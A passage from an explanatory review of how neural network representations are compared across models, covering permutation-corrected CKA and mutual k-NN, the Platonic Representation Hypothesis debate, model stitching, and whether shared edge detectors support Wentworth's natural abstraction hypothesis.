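Suppose that chance scores have mean μ and that each exceeds μ by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ measures their spread. The probability that any of M scores does so is then at most M times as large. Gröger and colleagues use this to prove that the expected maximum is at most

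μ + σ(√(2 log M) + 1/√(2 log M)).

The bound holds even if the scores are not independent. It is about 3.5σ above the mean for 144 pairs and 3.9σ for 864, so the inflation grows slowly with the number of layers.

For mutual k-NN, searching many layer pairs raises the chance score only slightly. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the standard deviation σ of the chance score is about 0.001 if the overlaps at different inputs are independent, so searching 864 pairs raises the expected chance score from 0.0098 to at most about 0.014. Herbst and colleagues' best score for a vision and a language model was ten times that. The effect can be much larger for CKA because deeper models also tend to be wider, and some of their layers have high chance scores even before the search.

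Searching for the best-matching layer affects a single summary score more than a full profile. If a profile shows each layer's best match in another model, every point is a maximum over the same number of layers, so the search raises mutual k-NN by about the same small amount at every depth. But when the true profile is nearly flat, chance may determine which depth has the highest score.

### What survives a permutation test

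Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and layer search by measuring the chance score directly:

1. Shuffle the inputs for one model, so that each of its activation vectors is paired with the wrong input in the other model. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold c that about 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed.
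4. Replace the real maximum T with (T − c)/(1 − c), or with 0 if T is below c.

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score remains 1.

The team applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' photographs and captions. They then correlated the scores with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
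|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 of the pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

More capable models still tended to agree more on measures of neighbours, but this trend largely disappeared on measures of global geometry. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the models share some global geometry.

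Shuffling doesn't correct for images that look alike, because it stops matching each image with itself across the two networks and so removes the pixel similarities they share. Two untrained networks could still have a high corrected score on the same photographs. When Gröger and colleagues passed shared inputs through unrelated random networks, corrected CKA stayed at zero, but the inputs were random noise with no groups of similar items. Studies of early layers therefore need an untrained baseline as well as a permutation test.

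### Can the correction erase a real trend?

*From Plato to Aristotle*, released in October 2026, argues that it can, because the highest real score and the highest chance score may come from different pairs of layers. An invented example with CKA shows how:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best-matching layers | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Chance score of those layers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
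| Highest chance score of any layer pair | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Score corrected by the layers' own chance score | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Score corrected by the highest chance score | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The best-matching layers become more similar in the larger model, but the last row shows a decline. Mutual k-NN avoids this discrepancy because its chance value is the same for every pair of layers.

The paper tested the argument on four families of language models by correlating model size with similarity to 17 vision models. Calibrating the maximum CKA changed the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. In all four families, the threshold tracked the highest chance score. The team had predicted a drop for Pythia too, but its trend remained because its raw scores grew about four times as fast as the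 threshold. When the team fixed the comparison at the middle or last layer, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in every family.

These results make global convergence an open question again. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. The fixed-layer results also depended on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues' method limits extreme activations before scaling each vector to unit length. Without the limit, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual k-NN, so preprocessing can affect neighbour measures too.

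The two studies also differ on bias-corrected CKA, whose chance value is zero at every layer. Calibration removed its trend in Gröger and colleagues' study but changed it by no more than 0.06 in the reply, possibly because the first study compared models across families by capability and the reply compared them within families by size. For a depth profile, correcting each pair of layers by its own chance score makes sense, since one threshold for the whole model would penalise layers with a low effective dimension.

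### Neighbours, distances and scale

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) raises a different objection. Mutual k-NN and CKA differ both in scale (local versus global, respectively) and in whether distances count. Either difference could explain why only one of the trends persisted.

To separate them, the paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and scores two models by the share of links their trees have in common. After the permutation correction, this score still generally rose with capability. The trend weakened when the linked distances also had to agree, as it does for mutual k-NN, which suggests that distance matters more than scale.

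However, the distance test is very strict. It weights each shared link by exp(−|log(a/b)|/t), where a and b are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models and t sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1 but 0.00007 at t = 0.01, the setting the paper calls moderate. Scores at that setting can therefore be low even when the distances roughly agree.

The tree is also less global than it seems. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The remaining links overlapped more than expected by chance in most model pairs, but this overlap had no established trend with model size.

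Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour scores can fall as the set of inputs grows. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports the same effect in much smaller sets. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, median mutual k-NN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while for Pythia models trained from different seeds it hardly changed. The number of inputs therefore affects how much more similar two language models seem to each other than to a vision model.

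### Similar geometry and similar function

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, which geometric scores don't show even when corrected, and it gives a different depth profile. Bansal and colleagues stitched together networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, and error rose by at most about 3% at every layer. CKA between seeds varied and could be close to zero.

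When the lower layers came from an untrained network, the penalty was high, especially at deeper layers. Successful stitching near the output is therefore good evidence that the lower network has learned something useful, but it is weaker evidence near the input, where using untrained layers carries a smaller penalty.

Stitching shows less of a decline partly because it allows more differences between networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that measured similarity rose as the permitted transformation widened from rotation, to rotation with scaling, to any linear map with a shift. Stitching also ignores differences that don't affect the task, such as how each network arranges photographs of cats.

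Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, while CKA can show only that they differ. Bansal and colleagues improved weaker networks by giving them lower layers from networks that were wider or had been trained on more data or for longer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* found that stitching often works in one direction but not the other, because one layer has lost information that the other retains. It recommends testing both directions.

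Geometric agreement and stitching success are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that kernel alignment, the kind of agreement CKA measures, can bound the error after stitching. Close geometric agreement can therefore guarantee successful stitching under the theory's assumptions, but the reverse is not true.

Good stitching performance doesn't guarantee that two layers do the same job. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that judging stitching by the output alone can hide differences in which inputs produce the same activations. Hernandez and colleagues could also stitch layers at very different depths, so good performance doesn't identify which layers correspond.

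### How well the main findings hold up

The main depth findings have passed different checks, and none has been tested against every distortion described here.

| Finding | Measure | Check against a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained from different seeds share some individual neurons | Permutation score | Yes, random rotation of the neurons |
| Similarity between vision networks falls with depth | Regression, Procrustes and permutation | Yes, untrained networks and held-out images |
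| Vision networks with different objectives diverge mainly in late layers | Mostly CKA | Partly, networks with the same objective but different seeds; shared images may still raise the early scores |
| Language models' layers correspond along most of their depth | Mutual k-NN | Yes, shuffled similarity matrices |
| Language models agree most in the middle | Neighbour ranks and SVCCA | Partly, random feature pairings for SVCCA; other measures give flatter profiles |
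| Vision and language models agree most in later layers | Mutual k-NN | Yes for chance and layer search, but the size of the score depends on the number of inputs |

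## Do shared edge detectors support the natural abstraction hypothesis?

Image networks trained under very different conditions often develop edge detectors in their first layers. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different learners will agree on concepts such as trees and cars, which are higher-level than edges. How much the shared edge detectors support the hypothesis depends on exactly what it claims and on what else could produce them.

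### Information that stays relevant at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, treats an abstraction as a summary of the information about a system that matters far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but predicting the far end of the gearbox requires only the gear's rotation angle, because noise in between wipes out the details of individual atoms. In lecture slides, Wentworth argues that science could not work as it does unless small summaries like this were common.

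*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second, human compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners will find and use approximately the same summaries.

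Abstractability, a claim about the world, and convergence, a claim about learners, could each be true without the other. There might be good summaries of the world that a network never learns because its task doesn't require them. Two networks might also converge on something that summarises the world badly, such as a photographer's watermark that appears on every training picture of a horse.

Critics of Wentworth's research programme point out that convergence also requires the set of natural abstractions to be roughly discrete. For example, a gear has a rotation speed ω and a temperature T. If any combination of the two counted as a natural abstraction, one learner could track ωT, another ω²T and another ω²T³, and no two would have quite the same concept.

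In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth defends the claim that abstractions are discrete by pointing out that people can learn a new word from a few examples. This would be impossible if the word could have a vast number of slightly different meanings. He also accepts that the concepts people form depend on their needs, since people on a tropical island may never form a concept of snow. The hypothesis therefore doesn't require every mind to have every abstraction. This makes it harder to test, because whenever two systems fail to share a concept, a defender can reply that one of them had no use for it.

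### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines which latent variables count as natural. Let X₁ to Xₙ be parts of the world and Λ a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately.

Mediation means that once we know Λ, the parts tell us nothing more about one another:

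P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ).

Redundancy means that any single part is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i,

where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xᵢ, measured in bits, and ε is small.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. We can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, examining the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no information about those in a distant chunk. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph meets the redundancy condition, since any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. It may fail the mediation condition, because the patches can have other things in common, such as the lighting.

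Wentworth and Lorell use these conditions to prove a result about translation between two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the parts and each use a latent variable that satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy, then Bob's variable determines hers. This is because every mediator must contain everything the parts have in common, including any redundant variable.

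Conversely, if every mediator Bob could use determines Alice's latent, then that latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his mediator, so each must determine Alice's latent on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The bias mediates between the batches. The second batch nearly always reveals the majority side of the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can work out the majority side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average.

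Wentworth and Lorell intuitively expect a neural network to learn natural latents, but none of this proves that it will. They give two reasons for their expectation. A system that can pass only a little information from one part of its input to another should favour the smallest mediator. A system that must cope with unreliable inputs should favour information that many of them repeat.

The theorem's assumptions also fit image classifiers poorly. A classifier is trained to predict labels, which doesn't require it to model how one part of a picture relates to another. Models that predict missing patches or the next token fit the assumptions better.

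### Is an edge a natural latent?

A made-up example shows how far an edge meets the two conditions. The pictures are five pixels wide and several rows high, and every row is black up to column Λ and white after it. Λ is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the edge's position before we look at a picture.

| What we see | Remaining uncertainty about the edge |
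|---|---|
| One pixel in column 1 or 5 | 2 bits |
| One pixel in column 2 or 4 | 1.19 bits on average |
| One pixel in column 3 | 1 bit |
| One complete row | 0 bits |

The edge is a natural latent if we treat each row of the image as a part. We can work out the edge's exact position from any single row, and once we know it, the rows are independent of each other. If we treat each pixel as a part instead, redundancy fails because one pixel isn't enough to locate the edge.

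*Calculating natural latents via resampling* notes that requiring each part to carry the information alone is stricter than the condition in Wentworth's earlier posts. A weaker version requires only that we can still recover Λ after removing any one part. This version holds when the parts are single pixels, because the other rows still show the edge.

Whether an edge counts as natural can therefore depend on how we divide up the image, which critics regard as a general weakness of the definitions. Defenders reply that physics favours dividing the world into local chunks, but pixels and short rows of pixels are both local, so this doesn't settle which division to use here.

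Real photographs complicate mediation too. If the lighting varies between pictures, the rows also share a brightness, so the edge's position no longer explains everything they have in common. An edge in a photograph is therefore at best one component of a natural latent over a small neighbourhood. It can still be inferred from many different groups of nearby pixels, as the theory requires.

### The argument from edges to concepts

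We can now set out the case for treating edge detectors as evidence:

1. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, different learners will find the small, redundant summaries that their environment contains.
2. An edge is a small, redundant summary of nearby pixels.
3. Image networks with different seeds, architectures and objectives usually learn edge detectors.
4. The hypothesis has therefore passed a test at the level of pixels.
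5. Concepts such as "dog" are summaries of the same kind, covering larger parts of the world.
6. Different learners will therefore probably converge on those concepts too.

The strongest part of the argument is that the networks could have learned different filters, because many sets besides edge detectors also remove the correlations between pixels. If each network had learned a different set, the idea that learners find the same summaries would have failed in the simplest case available, leaving little reason to expect agreement on more complex concepts such as dogs.

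Premise 3 has exceptions, such as the patches of opposing colours that some networks learn from very small pictures, but the word "usually" allows for them. Premise 5 is much weaker. Critics of the natural abstractions programme note that what information is relevant depends on distance. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but is lost in the noise for someone in another galaxy. An edge summarises a few neighbouring pixels, while "dog" must summarise whole animals seen from many angles in many places, so the fact that networks learn the same edge detectors doesn't guarantee that they will learn the same concept of a dog.

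### How much the edge detectors should change our minds

Shared edge detectors are weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because they are likely even if the hypothesis is false. The sharp, sparse structure of photographs is enough to favour edge detectors, whether or not networks also share high-level concepts.

Bayes' rule turns this into numbers. If H is the hypothesis and E the finding, then

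P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | not H)P(not H)].

Suppose we start undecided, with P(H) = 0.50. The other probabilities below are also invented, to show how the sizes compare.

| Finding | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | P(H) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks share edge detectors | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Networks don't share edge detectors | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
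| Networks share high-level concepts that pixel statistics don't explain | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Given shared edge detectors, the probability of the hypothesis is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.450) ≈ 0.52. They barely support the hypothesis because they are almost certain if it is true but nearly as likely if it is false. Given shared high-level concepts, the probability is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10) ≈ 0.78. This is much stronger support, even though the hypothesis makes shared high-level concepts less likely than shared edge detectors.

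The middle row shows why the argument from edges can seem stronger than it is. The hypothesis would have been badly damaged if independently trained networks had not shared edge detectors. But nearly everyone expected them to, so the finding adds little support.

Finding edge detectors in more networks doesn't help much either, because the networks aren't independent tests. If pixel statistics produce edge detectors in one network trained on photographs, they will probably produce them in the next. Ten independent tests would multiply the odds by 1.1 ten times and raise the probability to about 0.72, so ten of these networks would raise it by less.

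### Evidence from deeper layers

Better evidence would come from similarities that pixel statistics and architecture alone would not produce. Chen and Bonner found universal dimensions across vision networks, which one online reader called some of the strongest evidence yet for the hypothesis. These dimensions are better evidence than edge detectors because, in deep layers, they partly track what a picture shows. However, the main comparisons used only networks trained on ImageNet.

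Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined the content of shared dimensions more directly. They passed 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through 162 vision models and computed the similarity of every pair of photographs in each model's last layer before the output. They then approximated each table of similarities S by

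S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has one row per photograph and 50 columns of non-negative numbers. Each column is a dimension that lists how strongly each photograph belongs to it. If two photographs have values of (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2) on two dimensions, those dimensions contribute 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58 to their similarity.

The team scored each dimension for universality by matching the 50 dimensions of its model one-to-one with those of each other model, averaging the agreement and correcting it for chance. Online volunteers then looked at the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether the photographs shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither.

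Among the least universal dimensions, 78% had nothing recognisable in common, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% reflected a shared meaning, with or without a shared appearance. The proportion that shared only an appearance hardly changed with universality. The more universal dimensions were also easier to interpret at three earlier depths, and their semantic content increased with depth.

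This result distinguishes between the rival explanations much better than edge detectors do. Mahner and colleagues found that universality was near its minimum when they applied the same method to raw pixels, random noise and untrained networks, so pixel similarity and architecture alone don't produce these dimensions. Differences in objective, training data, model size and performance didn't explain them either.

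The agreement was far from complete. The highest universality score was 0.54, compared with a typical ceiling of 0.84 for independent runs of one model. Model-specific dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity structure as universal ones. Many different models therefore share some dimensions that people recognise as concepts, but much of what each model learns is specific to it.

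Other findings could also separate a world in which concepts converge from one in which only simple features do:

| Possible finding | Expected if concepts converge? | Expected if only simple features converge? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers share dimensions that follow kinds of object | Yes | Rarely | Found by Mahner and colleagues |
| Late layers stay similar on unfamiliar pictures | Yes | No | Kapoor and colleagues found that similarity falls |
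| Vision and language models agree on an item's closest neighbours | Yes | No | Koepke and colleagues found agreement mainly on broad neighbourhoods |
| Separately trained models recover the hidden variables of an artificial world | Yes | No | Doshi and colleagues found this in artificial languages |

The last of these resembles Wentworth's 2021 proposal to train learners in a simulated environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside them. Doshi and colleagues built the hidden structure themselves, so their test doesn't depend on human categories. But the transformers had the same architecture, and the experiment doesn't show whether the real world has such a tidy hierarchy.

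### Shared photographs and shared labels

Networks may learn similar representations of dogs because people gave them the same photographs and labels. Labels alone can make the last layers of two classifiers similar. Even without labels, people decide what to photograph, usually put an object near the centre and choose which pictures to publish. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* says that a model trained on captioned images has to learn the abstractions of the caption's language to predict the caption. Similarity that comes from these human choices may be useful for alignment, but it is weak evidence of what a system would learn without human guidance.

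*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* develops this worry into a rival theory, by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies despite different ancestry, because both needed to swim fast and efficiently. Octopuses also hunt in the sea but look nothing like them, because the shark's shape depends on having a backbone. Learners may likewise converge when they have similar data, goals and designs. The convergence among today's networks would then be real, but networks could diverge if any one of these changed.

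The essay illustrates this with work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels apples in normal photographs as people do, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make it label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people, such as giving a cloud a dark outline so that it looked like a snowy mountain. On this reading, human-like concepts depended on a detail of the classifier's design as well as on the photographs.

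A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* replies that the pressures that matter are close to universal, because every learner has to predict well and use limited resources efficiently. If those two pressures are enough, the rival theory makes nearly the same predictions as the original. Mahner and colleagues' result gives this reply some support, since differences in training data and objective did not explain universality. But all their trained models learned from images that people collected or generated, so the result can't rule out a common human influence.

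Evidence from people suggests that goals and tools also shape concepts. Another commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a journey by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand the method, and some thought the third island was an emergency refuge. The navigators found maps drawn from above hard to follow. Both ways of thinking work at sea, so the example supports the claim that useful abstractions exist more than the claim that there is one natural set.

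Wentworth's reply about snow partly addresses this case, since he allows different people to use different abstractions from the same pool. The reply would be more convincing if the theory could predict which abstractions a given learner needs.

### Shared geometry without shared concepts

Two networks can arrange pictures in the same way without representing the same thing. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply this point from the philosophy of mind to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their argument also applies to the natural abstraction hypothesis whenever the evidence for it consists of similarity scores.

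They rely on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor posed in the 1980s. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes a mistake. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and no mistake has occurred. Correlation alone can't distinguish the two descriptions. The same state also correlates with everything between the dog and the brain, such as the pattern of light on the retina.

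Similarity scores have the same limitation. Suppose nearly every dog in a set of photographs is on a lead. One network might track dogs and another might track leads, yet the two could have the same nearest neighbours for almost every picture. Photographs of dogs without leads, and of leads without dogs, would distinguish the two networks. But they wouldn't distinguish a network that tracks dogs from one that tracks some other property that always accompanies dogs.

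Landau and Keren favour theories in which what a state represents depends on its function, or what the rest of the system uses it for. Older versions of this view based function on evolutionary history, which would exclude neural networks. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning and feedback to establish functions too. On his account, researchers would need to show how later parts of a network use a representation and how it contributes to success and failure at a task.

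Dumas and colleagues moved a language model's activations between prompts and changed which concept the model expressed, which shows that later layers use the information in those activations. But this evidence comes from within single models. To show that two networks share a concept, researchers would need to find matching representations in both and show that changing them has the same effects.

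Natural latents offer a partial reply to the disjunction problem. If natural abstractions are discrete, "dog" may be one of them while "dog, or horse in poor light" is not, because combining the two explains less of what different views of an animal have in common. A network that has learned a natural latent would then have a determinate concept, and classifying a horse in poor light as a dog would be an error. But this reply depends on natural abstractions being discrete, and critics note that the existing theorems don't establish this. It also doesn't distinguish between two variables that always determine each other, since the theory treats them as equivalent.

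### Abstractions that lie in no single layer

Most of the evidence comes from comparing one layer with another. But a network might spread an abstraction over several layers, or compute it only for the inputs that require it. Two networks could then share an abstraction even if no pair of their layers had a high similarity score. Searching every layer for the best match, as Wang and colleagues did with Pythia and Mamba, solves part of this problem but misses features that exist only as a combination of several layers.

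Natural latents don't predict where an abstraction should appear, or in what form. The theorem shows that one learner's latent is a function of another's, but that function could be extremely complicated. Critics give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. A scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but nobody could read it. Two networks could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still have a low CKA, because CKA detects only similarity in linear geometry.

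Low similarity between layers is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. But if any hidden encoding counts as agreement, the hypothesis becomes trivial. The pixels of a dog photograph already determine everything a network can work out about the dog from them, so in that sense even an untrained network that loses no information "has" the concept. A useful test must limit the computation used to extract the abstraction. For example, researchers could train a linear classifier on one network and apply it to another after aligning the two. They would also have to choose the candidate abstractions and the layers to search before seeing the results, so that a failure could count against the hypothesis.
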